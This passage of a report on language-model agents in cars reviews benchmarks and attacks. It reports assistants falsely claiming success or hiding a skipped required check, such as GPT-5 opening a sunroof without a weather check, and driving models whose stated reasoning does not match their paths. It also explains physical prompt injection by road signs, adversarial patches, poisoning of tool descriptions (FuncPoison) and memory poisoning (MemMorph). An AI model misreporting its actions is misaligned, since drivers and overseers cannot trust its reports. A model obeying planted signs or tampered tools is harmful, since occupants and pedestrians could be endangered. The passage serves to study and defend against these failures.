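| Contradictory | 45.5 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 40.2 |

Vague instructions reduced completion in all four columns. Rewording and typing errors had mixed effects, and on the full track both helped LMDrive. Hamid and colleagues don't take this as robustness, since a system that understood the instruction should drive about the same with or without such changes. The gain from typing errors also seems fragile, because typing errors lowered LMDrive's overall driving score on the full track when the altered instructions came from GPT-4o rather than templates.

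The cars mostly failed by taking a wrong turn or getting stuck, not by breaking more traffic rules. With vague instructions, BEVDriver's infraction score improved on both tracks because a car that leaves its route early has less time to commit infractions. A safety record based only on infractions would therefore miss these failures.

The test is somewhat unfair to the two systems. "Make a turn up ahead" doesn't specify a direction, so a good human driver would ask which way to turn. Both systems also use fairly small, old language models. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, more recent models averaged 0.92 out of 1 at understanding navigation requests that only hinted at what the user wanted. They varied much more in how well they asked for clarification.

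### Requests the car cannot fulfil

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a benchmark from BMW and Augsburg University, tests whether an in-car assistant asks when it should and admits when something is impossible. It gives the assistant 58 tools, covering functions such as navigation, charging, email and windows, and 19 rules to follow. Another language model plays the user.

The benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 impossible ones and 50 ambiguous ones. To make a task impossible, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or part of its result, and the assistant passed only if it admitted the limitation. In the ambiguous tasks, the assistant had to look up the missing detail if it could and ask the user only if it couldn't. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model passed in all three attempts.

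| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 57 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 59 | 41 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 48 | 32 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 31 | 22 |

Inconsistency was a large part of the problem. GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% every time. An owner who has seen the assistant handle a request correctly cannot assume it will do so again.

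Kirmayr and colleagues found that in about 40% of GPT-4.1's failures on the impossible tasks, the model reported success for an action it had not carried out. In about 70% of GPT-5's failures on these tasks, the model hid that something was missing. For example, the rules required a weather check before opening the sunroof, and when that check was unavailable, GPT-5 could open the sunroof without mentioning this. Such an omission is harder for a driver to catch than a false report of success because the sunroof does open. On the ambiguous tasks, about 90% of GPT-5's failures came from acting or asking before it had gathered the available information.

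The simulated user also made mistakes, and in a five-run check these alone spoiled 8 of the 90 impossible tasks for GPT-5. The scores are therefore a little too low. The benchmark also excludes, by design, the fixed checks that a production car would have around the assistant.

Such checks help. *Policy as Code* (2026), a later entry on the benchmark, wraps the model in program code that checks which tools are available and marks unknown values as unknown. Tasks that require admitting a missing capability became its strongest category. It passed all three attempts on 60% of a hidden set of tasks, against 50% for the runner-up, although the runner-up solved more tasks at least once.

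### When the stated reason and the driving disagree

Some driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path, but the explanation may not be the cause of what the car does next. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) checked whether explanations and paths agree, using ten models and a collection of rare scenes such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather. They extracted the steering and speed actions from each explanation and compared them with the planned path.

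Depending on the model, at least one action disagreed with the model's own explanation in 50% to 97% of the scenes. This measure is strict because a single mismatch counts against the whole scene. Counted individually, 50% to 77% of the actions matched. Planning good paths did not guarantee agreement. Alpamayo 2, a driving model from Nvidia, planned the best paths of the ten models but agreed fully with its own explanation in only 14% of scenes.

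Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the stated actions or the planned path was better when the two disagreed. They turned the stated actions into a path with a simple model of how a car moves, and scored it against the original. The stated actions scored better for eight of the ten driving models. For AutoVLA, they scored better in 86% of the disagreements that weren't ties. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the best planners, whose original paths usually scored better. These scores come from planned paths in recorded scenes, where other traffic could not react.

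In a simpler comparison, Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction was left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may undercount matches in small manoeuvres, because a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend can still end up to the left. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset.

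Even agreement like AutoVLA's doesn't prove that the explanation caused the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some systems generate the text and the path from the same visual features, with neither depending on the other. To test for dependence, Manalu and colleagues edited the explanations without changing the images and measured how much the path changed. For AutoVLA and a model called ORION, changing the text's meaning affected the path about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected it about 16% as much. These models seem to need some text in that position but make little use of its meaning.

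For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the explanation's meaning had an effect 14% to 19% as large as that of the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable effect on the same model, even when the inserted explanations called for emergency braking in one run and hard acceleration in another. In both studies, the cameras had far more influence than the explanations.

If the path hardly depends on the explanation, an invented detail there may not affect the driving much. Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models' explanations nonsensical and still got largely sensible paths. The cascade from a misread sign is a greater danger in a design like Eslami and Yu's, where one agent's text is the next agent's input. The drawback of weak dependence is that a supervising driver or an accident investigator cannot rely on the explanation to learn why the car acted.

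### What reasoning models gain

The main argument for reasoning models in driving is that rare situations require general knowledge that a system trained on ordinary traffic may lack. Wagner and colleagues found some support for this. On their scale from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like an expert), the reasoning models Alpamayo 2 and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 5.06 and 4.69, while the best of three models without explicit reasoning scored 3.52. But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored lower than that, at 3.13.

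It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the reasoning text. When the researchers hid that text from the part of the model that plans the path, the scores of both Alpamayo models rose slightly. The gain may come from what the models learned in training, or from reasoning they don't put into words.

The evidence is more direct for cabin assistants, because Kirmayr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score by 11 percentage points on ordinary tasks and 9 on impossible ones, but made no difference on ambiguous ones. Reasoning can also be far too slow for a driver waiting for an answer. GPT-5 took about 23 seconds per model call in these tests.

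### Checking against sensors, maps and the plan itself

Eslami and Yu recommend checking the agents' beliefs against earlier moments, other sensors and the map. In the example of the dirty sign, the map would show a limit of 80, and other cars would be passing at about that speed. Neither source is conclusive, since the map may lack a temporary limit and other drivers may be speeding. But if they disagree with the reading, the car could treat it as doubtful and keep it out of long-term memory. Eslami and Yu want to keep the fixed safety check as a fallback for when these comparisons take too long.

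Liao and colleagues build a kind of cross-check into the model. Their system can plan from cameras, from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), or from all its sensors together, including radar. It selects the output the model rates most probable and uses it to adjust the model to current conditions. This could help when fog impairs the cameras but not the radar. However, because the system relies on the model's own confidence, it could select an output that is confident but wrong.

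Another approach compares the explanation with the path while the car is driving. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists such monitors alongside training methods that reward agreement between the two. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this monitoring is difficult because the explanation refers to things in the scene, such as a truck ahead, while the path is only a list of coordinates. A monitor must work out where the truck is before it can judge whether the car is yielding to it. Even a perfect monitor would miss the error caused by the dirty sign, because the explanation gives the limit as 30 and the car slows to 30, so the two match.

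### The same error, spoken or acted on

An extreme example of a spoken error comes from *CarExpert* (2023), an in-car question-answering system. When asked how to get out of the car while driving on the highway, it answered that the user could do so by pressing the button. Hardly any driver would follow that advice. A wrong speed limit is more believable, but a driver who hears "the limit here is 30" can still look at the road and ignore the statement.

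Drivers can discount an assistant's claims only if they can check them. If an assistant says it has added a charging stop when it hasn't, the driver may not find out until the battery is low. The missing weather check in CAR-bench is even harder to notice because the driver hears nothing that could raise a doubt.

When the same wrong speed limit goes straight into planning under supervised driving, the car slows before the driver hears a reason. The driver has to notice the change and decide it is wrong before overriding it. A plausible explanation, such as roadworks ahead, may delay that decision, especially if the driver already trusts the system too much. In driverless driving, nobody in the car is responsible for checking the limit, so the error can remain in the plan until another sensor, the map, a later sign or a fixed rule contradicts it.

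## Instructions planted in what the car sees

The dirty speed-limit sign caused trouble because the model misread it, whereas a planted instruction works when the model reads it correctly and follows it. To carry out prompt injection through a sign, an attacker only has to put a printed sign where the car's cameras will see it. The attacker needs no password, wireless link or access to the car's software.

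### Why a model can take a sign as an order

A vision-language model turns the camera image and the written request into vectors of the same kind, and a language model then works on both together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write this as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the image, p is the written request, f_v and f_t turn them into vectors, f_l is the language model and y is its output. The language model therefore receives the carmaker's standing instructions and a stranger's poster in the same form, and must infer from context which to follow.

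Older attacks on cars targeted sign classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or a particular speed limit. The attacker alters a sign's appearance until the classifier picks the wrong label. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes such an attack on a commercial car on real roads, using speed-limit signs altered in ways that people would not easily notice. An attacker cannot instruct such a classifier to turn left, because it can only pick labels from its list.

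Making a model better at reading text doesn't remove this weakness, and may make it worse. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, and found that an attack's success depended on whether the model could read the text and whether it refused to comply. Refusal probably helps less in traffic than in a chatbot, because an order to drive on looks harmless unless someone is in front of the car.

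### Street photographs and a small robot car

Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can show the cameras a sign with text on it, and may remove it afterwards, but cannot touch the vehicle or alter its camera feed. They also assume the attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows its task and standing instructions. This is plausible for an off-the-shelf model but less so for one that a carmaker keeps private.

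The driving tests targeted DriveLM, a research system that takes six camera views, answers a series of questions about the scene and then chooses an action such as braking or turning. DriveLM ran on photographs of real streets with two models, GPT-4o (2024) and the much smaller InternVL2.5-8B. The attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. On the photographs used to prepare the signs, it succeeded in 81.8% of cases with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL.

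The researchers then tried the signs on new photographs, and printed other signs to test on a small robot car with a second robot blocking its way. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
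| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the new street photographs even with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect came from the sign.

All these rates measure answers to photographs, not crashes. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), however, the printed signs also overrode the robot car's navigation in a university hallway. The fullest test of a moving vehicle used a simulated drone. Given two roofs, it landed on the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without a sign.

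A simple sign often fails. In two examples, someone held up a plain sign with a short order while pedestrians were crossing, and DriveLM with GPT-4o still chose to stop. Changing only the colours of one of these signs made it work. But when the researchers used plain signs with wording that had done well in earlier trials, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for the full attack. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that the team does not yet understand why such models answer one way and then another. Without that understanding, a carmaker can't rely on these failures as a defence.

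GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it erred despite seeing the hazard. In one robot-car test, it noted the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but took the sign as evidence that driving forward was safe.

Distance is a more dependable obstacle to these attacks. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from around 2024, with an attacker who could not query the target system or know what its user had asked. In an outdoor simulator, GPT-4o followed the planted text in 92% of cases when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, but in only 8% when it filled 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate dropped from 72% to zero by the time the object had shrunk to 5% of the picture.

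By geometry, a one-square-metre sign fills 3% of a widescreen picture only when it is within about 4 metres of a camera with a 90-degree view. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds. A sharper camera or a narrower view would allow the sign to be read from farther away, and a car waiting at a crossing has much longer to read it.

### Signs the car has to obey

Roads are full of text that a car must not ignore, so the model can't simply be made to ignore all text in the scene. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, April 2026) tested seven models for two errors, following misleading text and ignoring helpful text. Each model received a user's request and a picture containing text that conflicted with the request. Some of the text was helpful, such as a warning that an appliance was out of use, and some was misleading, such as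 an order to do a different task.

Most of the models could read the text when asked, but often left it out of their plans. In the comparison below, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful text. A test of attacks alone would make its security look excellent.

The proposed defence splits the work into three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the picture without judging them. The second compares that list with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies the text as a legitimate constraint or a distraction. The third makes the plan, following the text if it is legitimate and the user if it is not.

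| Model | Misleading text followed, before → after | Helpful text followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

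Both listing the text and judging it are necessary. When Gemini only listed the text before planning, it followed misleading text 36.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% with no defence. When it judged the text without making a separate list, it followed almost no helpful text. With a cruder defence that removes any text it detects, GPT-4o followed neither misleading nor helpful text.

These rates come from image-editing and household-robot tasks. For driving, Chang and colleagues show only individual street photographs they edited. In one, the user asked the car to drive forward and the unprotected model did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. In another, the model turned right because a billboard pointed that way. The defence corrected both errors, but two pictures are too few to show how often it would work.

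A harder problem with using this defence on roads is that a forged "Road Closed" sign looks like the sort of constraint the judging step should accept. The misleading texts in the measured tests were mostly out of place, like an instruction to drop whatever the robot was holding. Once the judging step accepts the forged sign, the planner sets the user's request aside. A forged wireless message about a closure would raise the same difficulty.

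A car could let a sign make it more cautious, but never let words alone cancel a reason to stop. This would block the attack at the pedestrian crossing and still let the car respect a closure. However, anyone with a convincing sign could delay the car or send it on a detour. Text may also slow a machine without giving it an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes scene text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. The three-call defence also adds delay, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge as a problem for driving.

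Robotaxis have already missed real road closures. In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) attributes the problem to a software issue, which may not have involved a language model. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports another recall in November, after California's motor vehicle regulator had banned the company from the state's freeways. A carmaker that made its software more likely to reject signs as fake could make this kind of error more common.

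### Patterns that only the model responds to

An attacker can also use a patch, a printed pattern computed to disturb a model, which needs no words. Earlier patch attacks targeted classifiers. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, March 2026) compared three driving models in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walked across, with the patch in a bus shelter's advertising panel. In the other, the car drove past a billboard at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier on its right. The table shows the share of video frames in which each model recommended accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning towards the barrier.

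| Model | Crossing | Highway | Both scenes | Both scenes, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

On average, the patch succeeded least often against OmniDrive, but OmniDrive was the most vulnerable between 10 and 25 metres. This range matters most for braking because the car has to commit to an action there. At those distances, the patch succeeded in 82% to 91% of frames at the crossing.

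The bad advice also persisted for an average of six to eight consecutive frames, or roughly three to four seconds at the sampling rate used. A common safeguard is to act only when several consecutive frames produce the same advice, but here that advice would have been wrong.

LeapVAD has a component that looks specifically for critical objects, and under attack it still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames, compared with 21% for Dolphins. Yet it recommended accelerating in 68% of frames. If both counts cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating in at least 16% of them. GPT-4o made a similar mistake with the robot ahead.

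Other results for patterns are weaker. Burbano and colleagues tested a patch on the model LLaVA in a drone-landing task. The patch worked in 10% of cases, or 40% when it covered most of the picture. Chang and colleagues added faint noise across a whole image, tuned to the model Qwen, and Qwen followed misleading goals in 85% to 94% of cases. The same noise worked on GPT-4o in at most about 1% of cases. An attacker who uses patterns therefore probably needs access to the target model or a closely related one, and Fernandez and colleagues queried the models to make their patches. Words work across models more easily because different models read the same language.

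### How much of this reaches a production car

None of these experiments planted an instruction in front of a production car. The closest evidence comes from tests of the older attacks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used four car models from leading US brands to test published patches meant to hide stop signs and speed limits. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, though a few attacks worked every time on a particular car's function. Planted instructions will probably also work less often on production cars, but the drop may not be the same size.

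Part of the explanation works in the attacker's favour when the sign is fake. Wang and colleagues found that production systems commonly remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. To hide a real sign, the attacker must fool the system at every moment when it could detect the sign. To plant a false one, a single success is enough. If the attack has probability p of working at each of n independent moments, then

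chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the results are about 3% and 97%. The tested systems store standard signs rather than free text, so the calculation applies to a planted instruction only if the car stores what it reads in a similar way.

The research systems are also simpler than a robotaxi. DriveLM chooses its action from camera images, and Fernandez and colleagues used a single front camera with no lidar. In a production car, lidar or radar would still detect the pedestrian regardless of what is written on a poster, and a conventional planner or a fixed safety check could reject the order to accelerate. Ling and colleagues note that such models are currently too slow for safety-critical control and mostly play an auxiliary role.

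These layers protect best against the most violent outcomes, because sensors can physically detect a person or a barrier. They protect less well against a false turn or closure, because the map may lack temporary roadworks and the safety check allows any safe and lawful detour. For a car with several sensors, a planted sign is therefore more likely to cause a wrong route or a needless stop than a collision. A car that lets a camera-only model choose its manoeuvres lacks these protections. Printed signs are cheap, which would raise the attack's feasibility rating for both kinds of car.

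### What a driver would catch

If the car starts to move off from a crossing with people on it, an attentive driver can see them and brake, even without knowing about prompt injection. The driver can usually also read the sign that caused the error, but Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese and Spanish worked too, so it may be in a language the driver can't read. A patch in an advertising panel gives even less warning, because the driver sees only what the car does next. At 30 km/h, a car 10 metres from a crossing reaches it in 1.2 seconds, which leaves very little time to notice the error and react.

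A well-made fake "Road Closed" sign would fool many human drivers too. They would turn round and never learn that the road was open. A supervising driver therefore adds little protection unless they know the area or see other cars driving through.

A driverless car has to settle both cases itself or ask for remote assistance. It cannot require proof that a sign is official. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication works where the trusted people are known in advance, as in a household, but not on a public street, where a road worker with a handwritten board may have good reason to redirect traffic. The car must decide whether the instruction makes sense given the road, the other traffic and its own task. Stopping while it decides is often safest at a crossing, but a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard.

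## Tool misuse: wrong calls, tampered tools and excess permissions

An agent can act on a road sign, a memory or a spoken request only by calling a tool, which is ordinary software that looks up information or operates part of the car.

### How a tool call works

Suppose an occupant complains that the car is stuffy. The agent's software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model picks one and writes a call, for example to open the front left window by 20%. A separate program reads the call, moves the window and returns the result as a line of text, which the model reads before it answers the occupant.

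Each step can go wrong:

1. The model reads the descriptions. It knows the tools only through these, so a vague or false description misleads it.
2. It picks a tool. It might open the sunroof in the rain when the fan would have been enough.
3. It fills in the inputs. A call to the right tool can still open the wrong window, or open it too far.
4. The software runs the call. It can enforce permissions, but it cannot tell whether the occupant wanted this.
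5. The model reads the result and usually takes it as fact, including when the tool is faulty.

Agents can also use tools to perceive the road. In Agent-Driver, the research system that AgentPoison attacked, a perception agent decides whether it needs to detect anything in the scene and, if so, picks a function, such as one that finds the object directly ahead. The function returns text, which the other agents use to plan. A bad tool call can therefore make the car misjudge the road as well as carry out the wrong action.

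A tool that works as described can still do harm if an agent calls it at the wrong time or with bad inputs. This can happen without an attacker. In the CAR-bench tests, GPT-5 opened a sunroof without the required weather check. If someone has tampered with a tool's description or code, an agent can reason correctly and still take the wrong action. Excess permissions do no harm on their own, but they increase the damage other mistakes can do, so an agent that only needs to read the tyre pressure should not also be able to unlock the doors.

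An agent's permissions matter even if the attacker has none. An app without permission to unlock the doors could pass text to an agent that has it, and the agent might make the call on the app's behalf. The door software would receive a valid request from a trusted source. This is one form of privilege compromise, which security engineers have long known in ordinary programs as the "confused deputy".

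The riskiest permission to give an agent is the ability to run code. Some office agents write and run short programs, which makes them flexible but allows remote code execution if an attacker's text can influence those programs. An assistant that sets the temperature and plans routes can do most of its work with a fixed list of functions, so a carmaker has little reason to take this risk.

### A tampered library of driving functions

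In *FuncPoison* (September 2025), Yuzhen Long and Songze Li of Southeast University in China tested attacks that tamper with the library of functions that driving agents share. The attacker can add functions or change their descriptions, but has no access to the language model or its standing instructions. An attacker might gain this access to the library by compromising a software supplier, without touching the car.

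The attack has two parts. First, the false function's description imitates the format the agent must use for its calls. Models trained to follow instructions tend to copy a familiar format, so the agent picks this function over more relevant ones. Second, the function returns false information, for example that the road is clear when it isn't.

Long and Li tested the first part separately on Agent-Driver. With a normal description, the agent selected the function 18.3% of the time. A description with a misleading statement about the scene raised this to 34.5%, and one that imitated the call format raised it to 98%. A reviewer who checks descriptions only for false statements could therefore miss the imitated call format, which was the more effective attack.

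Long and Li then measured the paths that two systems planned, Agent-Driver and AgentThink. Agent-Driver has four agents, for perception, memory, reasoning and planning, all fine-tuned from GPT-3.5. Only the perception agent calls functions. AgentThink was originally a single vision-language system. Long and Li split it into agents that reason and agents that call functions, which take turns.

| Measure | Agent-Driver, before → after | AgentThink, before → after |
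|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 1.46 m → 10.52 m | 1.57 m → 9.86 m |
| Deviation over 3 m, or a collision | 15.5% → 86.3% | 16.3% → 84.2% |
| Deviation over 6 m, or a collision | 2.5% → 82.3% | 2.4% → 79.5% |
| Collision | 0.25% → 4.58% | 0.31% → 3.57% |

The 86.3% attack success rate and the 4.58% collision rate come from the same attack on the same system. They differ because an attack counts as successful if the planned path strays more than 3 metres from the human driver's at any point in the next three seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time, so a plan that is about 7% slower ends 3 metres short. This is probably why 15.5% of cases meet the definition without an attack.

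An attack can succeed without causing a collision, which also requires the planned path to cross another object. A car that brakes unnecessarily or drifts into an empty lane may not hit anything. Only about 5% of the successful attacks on Agent-Driver involved a collision, but this is still a serious result because the attack made collisions about 18 times as frequent.

Both figures come from tests on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving recordings made in Boston and Singapore, so neither is a crash rate for real traffic. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car plans. If the car brakes hard, a vehicle behind it will not slow down in response, as a real driver might, which can make the collision rate too high. The rate can also be too low, because the plans cover only three seconds and an error has no time to build up as it would on a real drive.

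When the perception agent's false output went straight to the planning agent, about 80% of paths strayed by about 8 metres or more. When the output passed through the memory and reasoning agents first, some 30% to 40% of paths strayed by more than 20 metres, which is nearly half the distance a car covers in three seconds at 50 km/h. Long and Li suggest that the agents in between reinterpret the false output and reinforce it, much like the cascade that began with a misread speed-limit sign.

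Long and Li also tried eight defences that work through the agents' prompts or memory, such as marking where a tool's output begins and ends. The most effective lowered the attack's success rate from 86.3% to 78.7%, and rewording the prompts had no effect. Most of these defences are designed to catch hostile text from outside, but the agents treat their own function library as trustworthy.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a newer model may be less likely to copy an imitated format. That would help only against the first part of the attack. If an attacker changes the code of a function that the agent has good reason to call, even a much better model receives the false answer.

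The result also reflects a questionable design choice in Agent-Driver, which lets a language model choose how it perceives the road. Conventional driving software runs object detection continuously, so a tool description cannot influence whether it runs. A carmaker could keep detection running this way and let the agent choose only extra functions, such as a search for parking. As with the misread speed limit, a fixed safety check would help only if it had another source for the facts.

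### Steering the choice of tool through memory

An attacker can also influence which tool an agent chooses without altering any tool. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (May 2026) attacked the agent's long-term memory. They built nine scenarios with 200 tasks each, and every task offered a safe tool and a legitimate but hazardous one. In one example, the agent should examine a malfunctioning server but could instead use a tool that shuts it down immediately.

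The researchers added three false records to the 300 genuine ones in each scenario's memory. One looked like a technical fact, one like a report of a past incident and one like an operating policy. They made the hazardous tool seem the sensible choice by changing how the agent understood the situation, without specifying which tool to use. Because the records were of different types, they appeared to confirm each other. Unlike AgentPoison, which needs a trigger phrase in the scene, this attack works on any ordinary request of the right type.

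To choose the records, the attacker runs a copy of the agent with a small stand-in model, Llama 3 8B, and scores each candidate:

score(m) = (1/n) × Σ P(hazardous tool | qᵢ, m)

Here q₁ to qₙ are likely requests, m is the record as the memory system would store it, and P is the probability that the stand-in picks the hazardous tool given a request and m. The score is the average of these probabilities. The preparation is hard to detect because the attacker does not need to query the real agent.

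Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported success rates of up to 85.9%. The attack also worked when the records arrived through ordinary conversation, and it remained effective against three defences. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools and can run the same memory software, which is easiest when that software is open source.

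These were general-purpose agents, but an agent in a car could easily face a similar choice. If an occupant mentions an odd noise, the agent might read the fault codes, or it might ask the driving software to pull over. False records about similar noises could make it more likely to choose pulling over, and an inspection of the tools would find nothing wrong. The attack works only if the hazardous tool is on the agent's list of tools.

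### From the dashboard to the driving functions

The assistants from Google and Tesla have no listed tool for steering or braking, but they run in cars whose computers are connected to each other. Those connections determine which other computers an attacker could reach from the cabin.

Android Automotive OS runs directly on the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. Volvo, Polestar, General Motors, Honda, Ford and Stellantis use it or have announced systems based on it, according to *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026). A software layer passes vehicle data such as gear position, battery status and speed to the operating system and its apps, depending on their permissions. Commands travel from the system to the vehicle, and in *Harness*, Gong, Hong and colleagues (2025) list seats, locks and air conditioning among the things the cabin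 system can control. They found risks along the whole path from the screen through apps and services to the car's internal network.

In 2015, researchers remotely broke into the infotainment system of a Jeep Cherokee and interfered with driving functions, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes how such an attack might proceed today. An owner installs a malicious app from the car's app store, or the attacker uses a known flaw to run code on the infotainment system. The attacker must then get through the gateway, a computer that connects the car's networks and controls what passes between them. If the gateway is also vulnerable, the attacker can send forged commands to the brakes or steering. The paper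 rates the feasibility of putting unintended messages on the vehicle network as low, since it could take an expert up to six months. But the expert would need only public information and standard equipment, and could reuse the result on other cars of the same model.

In November 2026, Yanbo Xu, Yan Meng, Guoxing Chen and Haojin Zhu published *Head Unit at Risk*, a study of infotainment systems in the BYD Qin Plus, the BYD Song Plus and the Lynk & Co 06 Remix. According to Laskov's *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (2026), they demonstrated two attacks. One monitors a car's data remotely by intercepting its communication with the cloud. The other manipulates driver-assistance functions by compromising only the infotainment operating system.

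The second attack is more worrying for cars with agents because it starts and ends with software in the cabin. Drivers commonly use the touchscreen to switch assistance features on and off, so infotainment software is often allowed some control over those features. If an attacker switches off a feature that the driver relies on, supervised driving could become dangerous, even though the attacker hasn't taken over the steering.

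Researchers reported a less dramatic permissions failure in the BYD Qin Plus. An app with only ordinary permissions could read stored logs containing data such as the vehicle's identification number and seatbelt status. It could also redirect data from the vehicle's network that was meant for the manufacturer. GCVE's *Vulnerability Report*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that BYD confirmed and fixed both problems. The researchers tested a head unit on a bench, outside a car.

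Larger collections of flaws give some idea of where attackers might get in. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 automotive vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. External applications accounted for 36.2%, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, which logs and transmits car data, for 14.8%. About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating, according to *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026).

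*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) uses flaws from hacking competitions and gives more prominence to the cabin. Of its 297 flaws inside vehicles, 70.0% were in infotainment systems, or roughly a third of all the flaws it counts. It attributes a large share of the rest to cloud platforms. These counts depend on where people look and what they report, so the exact shares matter less than the agreement that connected software is a major weak point. An in-car agent typically depends on both the infotainment system and the cloud.

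These numbers don't count hacked cars. Öz reports that only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from the Gothenburg study's period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The data also end before carmakers gave their assistants the permissions they have in 2026, so the data describe the software around the agent more than the agent itself.

Criminals have nevertheless begun to attack head units. In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky found malware that had reached Android-based head units through an automatic firmware-update service. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* (2026) calls it the first documented case of its kind. The attackers wanted to commit advertising fraud and route internet traffic through the infected units. ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) notes that they were not trying to control the vehicle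 directly. But the case shows that an attack through the software supply chain, which FuncPoison assumes, is possible in practice.

### Signatures, permissions and confirmation

Signing is the obvious defence against a tampered tool. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the tool's contents, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key. Any later change to the tool makes the check fail. The signature has to cover the description as well as the code, because in FuncPoison the description alone determined which function the agent picked. A developer who thinks of descriptions as documentation might leave them unsigned.

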